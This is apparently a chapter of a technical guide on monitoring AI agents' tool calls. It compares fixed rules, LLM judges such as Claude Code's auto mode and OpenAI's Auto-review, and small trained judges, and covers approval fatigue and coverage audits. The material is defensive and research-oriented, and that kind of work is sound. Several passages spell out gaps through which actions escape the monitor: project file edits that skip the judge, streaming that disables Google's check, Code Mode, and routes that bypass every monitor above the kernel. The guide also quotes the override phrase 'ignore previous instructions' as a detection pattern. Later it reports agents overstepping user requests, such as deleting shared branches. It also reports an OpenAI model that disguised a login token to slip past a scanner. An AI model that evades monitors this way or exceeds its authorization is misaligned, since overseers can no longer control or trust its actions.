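Fixed rules could catch some errors in tool calls. A schema can catch a missing argument, and a rule can require a conflict check before every new calendar event. Irrelevant calls are harder to recognise, because relevance depends on the user's request.

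### What the checks cost

Fixed rules add very little delay. AgentSpec took 1.42 milliseconds to load its rules, then an average of 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate them for the coding agent and 1.11 for the robot. Yang reports less than a millisecond for AgentTrust's core rules and a few milliseconds for the whole process without a language model. By comparison, a model writing 60 tokens a second takes about 17 milliseconds per token. Running 100 AgentSpec checks would add about 0.3 seconds to a coding task, and those tasks took 25 seconds on average. Checks that contact another server or wait for a person can take much longer.

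The larger cost is the useful work that strict rules prevent. Prismor, an open-source monitor for coding agents, comes with three presets that its maker, PrismorSec, has scored itself. According to Help Net Security's *Prismor*, the preset for everyday development has 31% "coverage" and 9% "friction". The strictest preset cuts off the network and the shell, and scores 100% and 90%. (Coverage here seems to mean the share of risks the rules address, not the share of actions the monitor can inspect.)

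These figures are only the maker's estimate, but their direction is plausible, since a coding agent without a shell can't run its own tests. Prismor first logs what its rules would flag, so users can see how often a rule would interrupt normal work before letting it block anything. PrismorSec reports a delay of 0.8 milliseconds per call, measured over 10,000 simulated sessions.

### Changes between the check and the action

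An approved call can become unsafe before it runs. Suppose the monitor approves an email with the results to board@acme.example, a mailing list whose members all work at Acme. If someone adds an outside adviser to the list before the email goes out, the call will break the rule. The harness can prevent this by replacing the list with the individual addresses the monitor checked.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for database changes. One of its 16 operations promotes a snapshot, a saved copy of some data, for general use. While the agent prepares to do this, another program might add a harmless note to the snapshot's record, or it might mark the data as invalid, which should stop the promotion.

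In the main test, three guards that run at the moment of the change all stopped every unsafe action, but they differed greatly in how often they blocked an action after a harmless change.

| Guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---:|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| The record has a new version number | 80% |
| The conditions for the action no longer hold | 0% |

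The 80% depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. In a simulation with 16 other programs making changes, the version check needlessly blocked between 4.8% and 45.5% of attempts, depending on how many of the changes were harmless.

The third guard puts its conditions into the command that makes the change:

```
set promoted = true
where validation = "passed" and promoted = false
```

The database checks the conditions and changes the record in one step. A monitor that checks first and then sends a separate command leaves a gap in which the conditions can change. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change during that gap, 45.5% of cases had unsafe results, both with the separate check and with no check. When changes came at random times, the separate check failed in at most 0.2% of attempts because the gap was so short, while up to 66% of attempts were unsafe without any check. Checking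 immediately before the action removes most of the risk, even if the system can't combine the two. If a person takes ten minutes to approve an action, the system needs to check the conditions again afterwards.

The guards took a median of 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds, and the slowest alternative, a full database transaction, took 0.68 milliseconds. The version check works reliably only if the harness records the version number itself. When the check used the number the model had written in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, because some models often wrote the wrong number.

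Checking conditions also has a weakness, because someone has to list them. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, such as deleting a file that another job had just begun to use. The condition guard allowed all five, while the version check stopped three. For actions that are hard to undo, a builder could use both guards and accept some needless blocks.

### What rules cannot express

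A fixed rule can test only what its author can define in advance. Acme's rule blocks every email to an outsider that has results attached, including one to the company's auditor. The author can add an exception for the auditor's address, but an email to that address might be part of a legitimate audit or a mistake. The rule can't distinguish the two because the arguments of `send_email` don't include what the user wanted.

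Users also give vague permission. "Send the results to whoever needs them" doesn't define a list of addresses, so any list Progent's policy writer produces from it is a guess. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead to a policy that allows too much.

The meaning of a text is equally hard to capture with fixed rules. Prismor's patterns catch a file containing the words "ignore previous instructions", but they are less reliable when the agent is given the same instruction in other words. Prismor can send unclear cases to a language model. This takes longer, but the model can take the wording and context into account.

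Some attacks use only permitted calls. If a user asks an agent to buy a printer for under $200, a seller can plant text that persuades the agent to choose a poor printer for $190. The agent is allowed to use the purchasing tool and the price is under the limit. Shi and colleagues say explicitly that Progent can't stop this kind of manipulation.

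## Checking tool calls with a second model

Fixed rules can't determine whether the user wanted an action, because that depends on interpreting the conversation. A second language model, often called a judge, can read the conversation together with the proposed call. It has to decide whether the user authorized this action at this point in the task.

An ordinary action can fail that test. In software projects, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Deleting one is routine if the user named it, but may destroy a colleague's work if the agent guessed which one the user meant. Detectors trained on harmful text are little help here. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3Guard, one of the text detectors described earlier, on a set of agents' tool calls. It caught essentially none of the unsafe ones, although its accuracy was 71% because most of the calls were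 safe.

An agent may take a bad action because it does more than the user would approve, misjudges what the action affects, follows an injected instruction or pursues a goal of its own. The judge doesn't have to identify the cause, since the remedy is to block the call in each case.

### Approval fatigue

The obvious alternative is to ask the user for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long did this by default before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. By August, the figure was 97% (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

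People who have to approve dozens of commands a day tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Users also find ways to avoid the prompts. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Many users had written rules that approve any command starting with `python`, which allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete or upload files. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit inside OpenAI. One employee had permanently approved a command that starts a second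 copy of the company's agent with its protections off.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a judge. A proposed call goes through up to three tiers:

1. A fixed list allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. The user's own rules also apply, except for any that are broad enough to allow arbitrary code. According to Anthropic's current documentation, rules that forbid a call or require a prompt also run before the judge.
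2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check, because the user can review them later.
3. The judge checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The judge, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, works in two stages. The first stage reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then produces a single token meaning "block" or "allow". It is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reads the same material but reasons in writing before it decides. Only the final instruction differs between the two stages, so the second can reuse nearly all of the cached state from the first.

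Most of the judge's instructions are the same for every customer. The judge must assess what a command would do, however the agent has worded it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge must consider the script's contents. It must also treat several commands joined together as one action. Customers can edit the list of systems to trust, the actions to block and the exceptions. By default, the judge trusts only the code repository in which the agent is working. More than 20 default rules cover actions such as turning off logs, deleting cloud storage and running code copied from an outside repository.

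In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent wrote a command to delete every branch on the shared server that matched a pattern. The first stage should flag the command because it destroys work that may be impossible to recover. The second stage has to decide whether the user's request covers it. The user didn't name any branches and may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The judge is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user confirms it, so it should block the command. The agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After repeated denials, the software hands control back to the user.

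Anthropic tested the judge on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

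The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from few actions. If the judge missed 9 of 52, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic considers the judge a large improvement on having no checks, but arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 judged calls would have at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a denial. False alarms alone could produce that figure, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the judge is useful.

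Since March, Anthropic has added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the judge should refuse even if the user asks for them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to strengthen the judge. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks are more malicious than the agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% miss rate on the 52 real actions, for which the August article gives no new figure.

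### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies on a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system. The agent can typically read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands in the sandbox, but it can't use the network. It must request permission to do anything the sandbox forbids. Auto-review sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of to the user.

In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the request and a shortened transcript, and can run read-only checks if it needs more information. It returns a verdict with a reason. If it approves, the action runs. If it denies the request, the software tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route, and either to find a materially safer way to continue or to stop and ask the user.

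Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---:|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3. The researchers caution that these ratios depend on the task and on how the company has set up the sandbox.

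The researchers tested the reviewer's accuracy on synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection that would have run an attacker's code, stolen secrets or uploaded data. When deletions and data tampering are included, the prompt injection figure drops to 90.2%, though the researchers considered many of the additional misses too minor to block.

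Comparing the 90.3% with the 83% that auto mode caught means little, because the first figure comes from invented cases and the second from real ones, which are probably more ambiguous.

OpenAI's measurement of false alarms also relies on users having judged requests correctly. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, but some of those requests may have deserved a denial if approval fatigue had led users to click through prompts without reading them.

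These results date from April 2026, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort. In August, Anthropic noted in its comparison of the two systems that OpenAI had just released a newer version of Auto-review, so current error rates may differ.

### What the judge should read

Anthropic's judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. OpenAI's reviewer also receives the relevant tool results and the messages the agent showed the user. Neither receives the agent's hidden reasoning.

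The agent's prose is left out because it can be persuasive. An agent might write that a deletion is safe because "the user implicitly approved it earlier", and the judge might accept this without checking. Tool results carry a similar risk because a stranger may have written them. In the earlier example, a README contained a request for the user's passwords. If the agent obeys it, a judge that never receives the file can't be misled by it, and the call still looks wrong because the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords anywhere.

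The agent does read the file, so Anthropic uses a separate probe to look for injected instructions in tool results. If the probe finds any, it adds a warning before the agent receives the result. An attack then has to get past the probe and cause a call that the judge classifies as authorized.

Withholding tool results from the judge hides where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the agent may have looked up the user's jobs and found exactly one. Or it may have picked the job with the most similar name, which could belong to someone else. The judge receives the same call in both cases. CaMeL, described in the previous section, avoids this by recording the source of every value, but it requires a different kind of agent.

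When Anthropic gave its judge the agent's messages and the tool results, the judge did worse on overeager actions. A judge that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had clearly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either variant, and with a test set this small, modest differences could be due to chance. Trębacz and colleagues don't report a similar comparison for Auto-review, so there is little evidence for Anthropic's choice, though the reasoning behind it is sensible.

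Software can also look up the facts the judge needs and pass on only those. The newer version of auto mode does this in two cases. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, it gives the judge a list of what would be lost. Before the agent sends code to a repository, it checks whether that repository is public, because a command that is routine for a private repository may be a leak for a public one. In the job example, the harness could look up who owns abc123 and give the judge only the owner's name, which would leave an attacker little room to make an argument.

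When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's "user" is the first agent, so everything the first agent asks for looks authorized. Auto mode therefore checks each task when the first agent delegates it, while the judge still has the real user's messages. It checks again when the second agent returns its results, in case something that agent read has redirected it.

### Company rules in plain language

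Google sells a judge that also enforces a company's own rules. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes the service, which was in preview in November 2026. An administrator writes the rules in ordinary English, and each proposed call must pass two checks by a language model, one against the rules and one against the user's request.

Google's example is similar to the finance agent at Acme. Unreleased results may be sent only to company addresses, so the judge allows an email to the company's controller but blocks one to an outside investor. In a third case, the agent reads a document with hidden instructions to delete some drafts, and the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

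A second model could probably also catch the email that had the revenue figure in its body and no attachment, and so got past Acme's fixed rule. But a model is a poor replacement for rules about exact values, such as the one Google Cloud suggests for blocking refunds above $75. Google warns that its judge model's verdicts may vary, so a fixed rule is safer for a limit like this.

The judge reads the user's prompt, the chat history, the list of available tools and the rules. It also needs any fact that a rule depends on. For example, a rule that applies until the earnings announcement works only if the agent's instructions include its date.

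The most important limitation is that the gateway enforcing the rules, which sits between the agent and its model, doesn't evaluate streamed responses. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a streamed response produces either an error or no verdict. If there is no verdict, the tool call presumably runs unchecked, so a developer who turns on streaming to make an agent feel faster could disable the check without noticing.

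NVIDIA's software, described earlier, can stream text and still check tool calls, but with Google's service the developer has to give up streaming from the model. Losing streaming matters for a chatbot but hardly at all for an agent that works in the background.

Google recommends starting in a "dry run" mode, which records verdicts without blocking anything. Its setup guide gives no error rates, so a customer would need this mode to measure them. Each log entry also shows how many tokens the check used. In Google's sample, approving one refund took 1,859 tokens, of which 43 were output.

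### How people compare

Anthropic compared its judge with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks with an agent and approved or rejected its commands. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

Anthropic reports that the testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out the overlap:

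| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), so adding these testers to auto mode would have made almost no difference.

The testers also became less careful as they worked, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rejection rate stayed the same throughout.

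Anthropic ran this study and published it on the day it announced that auto mode would become the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers also probably did worse than ordinary users would, because they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. A developer has more reason to stop and read a command that would delete their own database.

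The commands probably favoured the judge too, because they were clearly dangerous. The judge is known to be weaker on actions that the user seems to have partly authorized, and in those cases the person who made the request knows what they meant. The study is therefore good evidence that people miss obvious dangers when they have to approve a long series of prompts. It doesn't show that auto mode is better than someone who reads each command carefully.

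Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but auto mode was optional at the time, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

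### Small models trained as judges

Anthropic and OpenAI use general-purpose models as judges. A developer who wants lower costs, or who can't send data to an outside company, could instead run a small model trained for the task.

StepGuard is one such model, with 4 billion parameters. The main difficulty in training it was keeping it from treating certain tools as dangerous in themselves. Zheng and colleagues generated groups of synthetic sessions that are identical up to a risky moment. In each group, the agent then takes the unsafe action in one session, refuses in another, and continues safely in a third. They also added sessions in which the agent uses the same tools for a harmless purpose.

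After the first round of training, StepGuard still blocked too much. It classified 91% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69% of safe ones. A second round gave more weight to whichever group had the lower accuracy at the time, which brought accuracy to 86% on unsafe cases and 78% on safe ones.

The researchers then tested StepGuard with an agent on three sets of tasks. On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection test described earlier, the share of successful attacks fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On AgentDyn, a similar test with more varied tasks, the share fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, and task completion dropped from 73% to 67%. On AgentHarm, where the user makes the harmful request, StepGuard reduced harmful behaviour by 85%, but the agent completed only 53% of the harmless tasks, down from 71%.

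Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, argue that a judge shouldn't have to choose between "safe" and "unsafe". Some actions are wrong whatever the user wants, while others depend on information that only the user has. Their judge, also with 4 billion parameters, can execute the action, ask the user or refuse. It gives each option a probability, and refuses if refusal is the most likely. Otherwise it calculates

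$$q = \frac{p_{\text{execute}}}{p_{\text{execute}} + p_{\text{ask}}}$$

and runs the action if $q$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing. Then $q$ is 0.67. With $\tau = 0.5$ the action runs, and with $\tau = 0.8$ the judge asks the user first. The operator can therefore choose how often the agent interrupts people without retraining the judge, and the setting never overrides a refusal. In the researchers' tests, the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a help desk.

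Safety Sentry chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model in the test. Part of this lead comes from training on thousands of examples labelled under the same scheme as the test, while the general models had only written instructions. On an email service that the researchers had kept out of the training data, the lead narrowed, with scores of 85% against 81%. There, Safety Sentry also consulted the user on 16% of the actions it should have simply run, up from 5% in the main test.

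The judge can also take a user's preferences into account. Chen and colleagues gave it short profiles, such as one for a cautious user who wants to confirm anything irreversible. They then tested pairs of cases in which the profile changed the correct answer. Adding the profile lowered Safety Sentry's accuracy only from 88% to 87%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 72% to 57%. Because an attacker might alter a stored profile, the researchers trained the judge to ignore any profile containing an instruction to bypass a safety limit.

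### How much delay a judge adds

The agent usually has to wait for the verdict, because it needs the result of one call before it can choose the next. In the AgentDojo tests, StepGuard took 0.6 seconds per call, about 200 times as long as the average AgentSpec check of a coding agent's action. With 4.2 calls per task, StepGuard added 2.5 seconds, or 7.24% of the total task time.

Safety Sentry added 1.57 seconds to the agent's 3.75 seconds per step, making each step about 42% longer. It is the same size as StepGuard and generates fewer tokens per verdict (78 compared with 196), so the difference in their speed presumably comes from the hardware and software that ran them.

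Shorter verdicts also take less time. The detector Llama Guard 3 has twice as many parameters as Safety Sentry, but on the same chip it needed only 0.15 seconds because it wrote just three tokens. However, it gives no reason for its verdict, so the agent gets no help in finding a safer alternative. Safety Sentry writes its decision before its explanation, so a harness could start an approved action without waiting for the rest.

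In a two-stage judge, suppose the first stage takes 0.3 seconds, the second takes another 3 seconds, and the first stage flags 8.5% of calls, as in auto mode. (The times are assumptions.) By the cascade formula, the average delay is

$$0.3 + 0.085 \times 3 = 0.56 \text{ seconds}$$

The delay on individual calls differs widely from the average. More than nine in ten calls are delayed by 0.3 seconds and the rest by 3.3 seconds, which nearly doubles a step that takes the agent 3.75 seconds. In a session with 40 judged calls, the total delay would be about 22 seconds, compared with 2 minutes if the judge reasoned about every call for 3 seconds. Someone who leaves a coding agent to work overnight won't notice either delay. But a single 3.3-second silence is awkward when a voice assistant is booking a table, so its builder should look at the slowest calls as well as the average.

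Sending fewer calls to the judge can save more time than making the judge faster. At an average of 0.56 seconds each, judging all 10,000 actions in OpenAI's example would take about 93 minutes, while judging only the 720 that needed to leave the sandbox would take less than 7. OpenAI advises companies whose reviewer handles too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first. They can add a folder the agent uses often, or allow a specific command such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. A rule that allows every `python` command would also reduce the number of reviews, but it would let harmful commands run without review.

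## Finding what the monitor never sees

The error rates in the previous section apply only to calls that reached the judge. An action that never reaches the judge gets no verdict and doesn't appear in the monitor's statistics.

### Coverage and recall

Coverage is the share of actions that pass a point where the monitor can inspect them. If the monitor checks a share $k$ of harmful actions and catches a share $r$ of those (its recall), the share it misses overall is

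$$M = 1 - k r$$

If a monitor checks 80% of harmful actions and catches 90% of the ones it checks, it misses 28% of all harmful actions (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). A test that included only checked actions would show a miss rate of 10%.

The $k$ in the formula is coverage of harmful actions, which can be very different from coverage of all actions. OpenAI's Auto-review checks only about 7% of an agent's actions, because the rest run inside the sandbox. That is fine as long as the sandbox prevents serious harm, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could take actions inside the sandbox that the reviewer never checks.

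A monitor that covers nearly all traffic can still miss many harmful actions. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents leaves out less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from custom or local setups. Those setups could account for much more than 0.1% of the harmful actions if people use them for unusual work.

### A stress test of auto mode

In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested both parts of the formula on Claude Code's auto mode in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clean up stored files. Each request left some doubt about which items the user meant. For instance, "My stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" covers one job but not a similarly named one that belongs to someone else. A fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

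The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A model labeled 142 of them as harmful, meaning that they affected something the user hadn't authorized. A person rechecked 50 of the model's 253 labels and agreed with 44.

| Task | Harmful actions | Checked by the judge | Blocked | Missed overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cleaning up stored files | 84 | 35 | 6 | 93% |
| The other three tasks | 58 | 56 | 21 | 64% |
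| All tasks | 142 | 91 | 27 | 81% |

The judge missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions it checked, or 70.3%. The other 51, about 36% of the total, never reached it. The formula gives the same overall miss rate as the table:

$$M = 1 - \frac{91}{142} \times \frac{27}{91} = 0.81$$

The unchecked actions were all edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without asking the judge. In the test, these files held the lists of jobs and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting an object, it often removed the object's entry from the list instead. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent did this because editing files was the most convenient tool it had, not because it was trying to avoid the judge.

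One task, cleaning up stored files, accounts for 49 of the 51 unchecked actions. Coverage of harmful actions in the other three tasks was 97%. In the test environment, removing a line from a local list also deleted files from cloud storage, which doesn't normally happen. But some real projects do work this way. Many companies describe their servers in configuration files, and software automatically adds or removes servers to match. The 36% is therefore specific to this test, but the same kind of gap could exist in any project whose files control something else.

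By the same formula, raising the judge's catch rate to the 83% seen in Anthropic's own test would have helped more than sending it every harmful action. With full coverage, the same judge would still have missed 70% of harmful actions. With the same coverage and an 83% catch rate on what the judge checked, the overall miss rate would have fallen to 47%. Even a perfect judge would have missed the 36% of harmful actions that never reached it.

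### Why this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure

Anthropic's 17% miss rate and the 81% from this test measure different things. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, while Anthropic used 52 actions from its employees' real work. Ji and colleagues treat the difference as evidence that the judge's accuracy depends on the task, and don't claim that Anthropic measured wrongly.

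Anthropic's figure is also for the judge alone, so 70.3% is the closest comparison. The 52 actions behind it came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. That set leaves out mistakes nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a judge to catch.

The stress test is a poor guide to everyday use, because few users make 128 ambiguous requests in a row. It better shows how withholding tool results weakens the judge. The judge missed 94% of harmful actions when the request named a single item and 78% when it covered a wide range, although differences between the tasks explain part of this gap. For example, a command that deletes a colleague's branch looks routine to a judge that lacks the list of branch owners.

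Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions that the judge checked. The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks. Each task ran only once in each mode, so this small difference could be due to chance.

### What has changed since April

Anthropic's current documentation lists a different default judge, Claude Sonnet 5, so the 70.3% may be out of date. Edits in the working folder still skip the judge, except for changes to protected files such as the agent's own settings and the scripts that run when a terminal opens. Ordinary data files, like the lists in the stress test, are not protected. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares approval systems for coding agents, describes the same exemption in a version of Claude Code from October.

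Some edits reach the judge later. If the agent changes a script to send passwords to an outside server, the judge should block the attempt to commit or upload that change. The block protects other people who would run the script, but it comes too late if the edit takes effect as soon as the agent saves the file.

The documentation also describes a gap in Code Mode, an optional feature in which the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The judge reviews the program once, before it runs, but not the individual calls. If the program computes an address or a file name while running, the judge presumably never receives the final value.

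### Fifteen routes to an effect

To look for gaps in a monitor's coverage, a builder needs a list of the ways an agent can act. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes from a model's decision to its effect. Some are ordinary calls to a tool server, a program that provides tools to the agent over a network or on the same computer. An agent can also start another program, open a network connection directly, delegate work to a second agent or schedule a job for later. A program it starts may keep running after the tool call ends. Some harnesses turn the model's ordinary text into file changes, with no tool call for a monitor to check.

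Toyoda and colleagues then consider eight placements for a control. A gateway is a server that relays requests between the harness and its tools. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open a file or connect to a network. The table gives the number of routes each placement should check, excluding those where the answer depends on the setup.

| Placement | What the control can read | Routes checked |
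|---|---|---:|
| No control | Nothing | 0 |
| Gateway to network tool servers | Full contents of each request | 1 |
| Same gateway, with direct network access blocked | Same | 1 |
| Gateway to all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | Same | 3 |
| The harness's own permission check | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 |
| Harness check plus a gateway | Both of the above | 5 |
| Rules engine inside the agent's process | Argument values | 5 |
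| Kernel | File paths, network addresses and which program started which | 13 |

Adding a gateway to a harness check gives the monitor more information about the same five routes but doesn't cover any new ones. Five of the 15 routes, including background programs and scheduled jobs, bypass every monitor placed above the kernel. Blocking network access closes a route without inspecting it, and is often the simplest fix when the agent doesn't need that route.

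The same product can appear in several rows. Microsoft's gateway for agents checks one route or three, depending on whether the customer sends local tool servers through it. A vendor therefore can't state a product's coverage without describing the installation.

### Wide coverage or full content

The placement that covers the most routes gets the least information about each action. Suppose Acme's finance agent emails the quarterly results to an outside analyst. A gateway in front of the email tool receives the recipient, the message and the attachment, so it can apply Acme's rule. A control in the kernel can record that a program opened `q3_results.xlsx` and then connected to a mail server. It doesn't record the recipient or the user's request, and its log also includes activity from every unrelated program on the machine.

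If the agent instead runs a script that sends the file directly, the gateway receives nothing, but the kernel still records the file and the connection.

*ActPlane* (2026) tries to combine the two. The agent, which has the context of the task, declares rules, and software in the kernel enforces them on every program the agent starts. When the software blocks an action, it returns an explanation, because an ordinary "permission denied" error tends to confuse the agent. The checks increase running time by 1.9% to 8.4%. The method still works only if someone can express the rule in terms of files, programs and connections.

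Toyoda and colleagues tested real products in these positions with 15 actions. Seven were tool calls, and eight were other actions, such as writing a file or opening a connection. They replayed fixed actions through the harness without a language model, so every run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and they compared this record with each product's log. They counted an action as checked if the product made a decision about it, prevented if something else blocked it, and bypassed if it took effect with no decision.

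The harness check combined with a gateway covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. ActPlane covered seven of those eight and no tool calls, so together they would have covered 14 of the 15. ActPlane's coverage is far below what the table suggests for the kernel, because a kernel-level product checks only the kinds of event its developers have connected it to.

These tests used only four of the 15 routes. The rest of the table comes from the researchers' analysis, which they developed with help from AI models, and nobody has yet confirmed it by experiment. "Checked" means only that the product made a decision, which may have been wrong.

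### Harm spread over several calls

A monitor that checks each call separately can miss what the calls do together. If a rule limits each payment to $500, an agent can pay the same supplier $450 twelve times, spending $5,400 without breaking the rule. A running total would catch this, but many harmful sequences are harder to define in advance.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model was trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the request contained a login token, so the model disguised the token to avoid detection. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but together they were an attempt to get around the block.

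The model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was avoiding the scanner. A monitor that reads the agent's messages could easily have caught this. Anthropic's judge receives neither those messages nor tool results, so it would have been shown both attempts but not the admission or the scanner's refusal.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the model appears to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier incidents with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the harmful actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity.

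That is encouraging but hard to assess, because OpenAI gives no figures and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out. Someone grading it by what it could have done might have called it serious.

Reading the whole session also takes more compute as the session grows. Suppose an agent makes 500 calls that each add 400 tokens to the record. A monitor that rereads everything after every call reads about 50 million tokens. If it checks after every 20 calls, it reads 2.6 million, but up to 20 actions can happen before it checks them. Cached state reduces the reading, as it does for text, if the monitor can keep a record of 200,000 tokens in memory. A sensible compromise is to check each call alone before it runs and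 review the sequence at intervals, with an extra review before anything irreversible.

The monitor can also lose information it needs during a long session. Claude Code shortens its record of a conversation when the record gets too long. Anthropic warns that if a user has told the agent not to upload any code, this may remove the instruction, and the judge will no longer have it. A fixed rule that forbids uploads isn't affected by the shortening.

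### How to audit coverage

An audit compares what the monitor recorded with what the agent did. It needs a test environment, a set of harmless actions and a record that the monitor doesn't control.

1. **List every route.** The 15 routes in *guardscope* are a good starting point. The builder should remove those the agent doesn't have and add any that are particular to the installation, such as files that control other systems. Text needs an entry too, along with any setting that changes what the monitor receives. With Google's service, for example, turning on streaming can remove the check on tool calls.
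2. **Mark where each route is checked.** Each entry should name the control, what it can read and whether it acts before or after the effect. Some routes will be blocked, and some will have no control at all.
3. **Confirm that the monitor is running.** Toyoda and colleagues begin each run with an action that the rules must refuse, and continue only if the refusal works and appears in the log. Without this step, a monitor that hasn't finished starting up looks like one with no coverage.
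4. **Run a harmless action on every route.** The action might create an empty file with a unique name or contact a test server that the company owns. Scripted actions are better than asking a model to perform them, because the model may choose a different route. At least one test should spread a forbidden but harmless result over several permitted calls.
5. **Compare the two records.** The operating system's log is suitable for files, programs and connections. For an email or a database change, the receiving system's own log is better, because the kernel doesn't record the content.

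| Monitor's log | Independent record | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Action happened | The monitor checked this action |
| Denied | No action | The denial worked |
| Denied | Action happened | The denial failed |
| No entry | Action happened | The action bypassed the monitor |
| No entry | No action | Something else blocked it, or the test never ran |
| Allowed | No action | The tool failed, or the independent record is incomplete |

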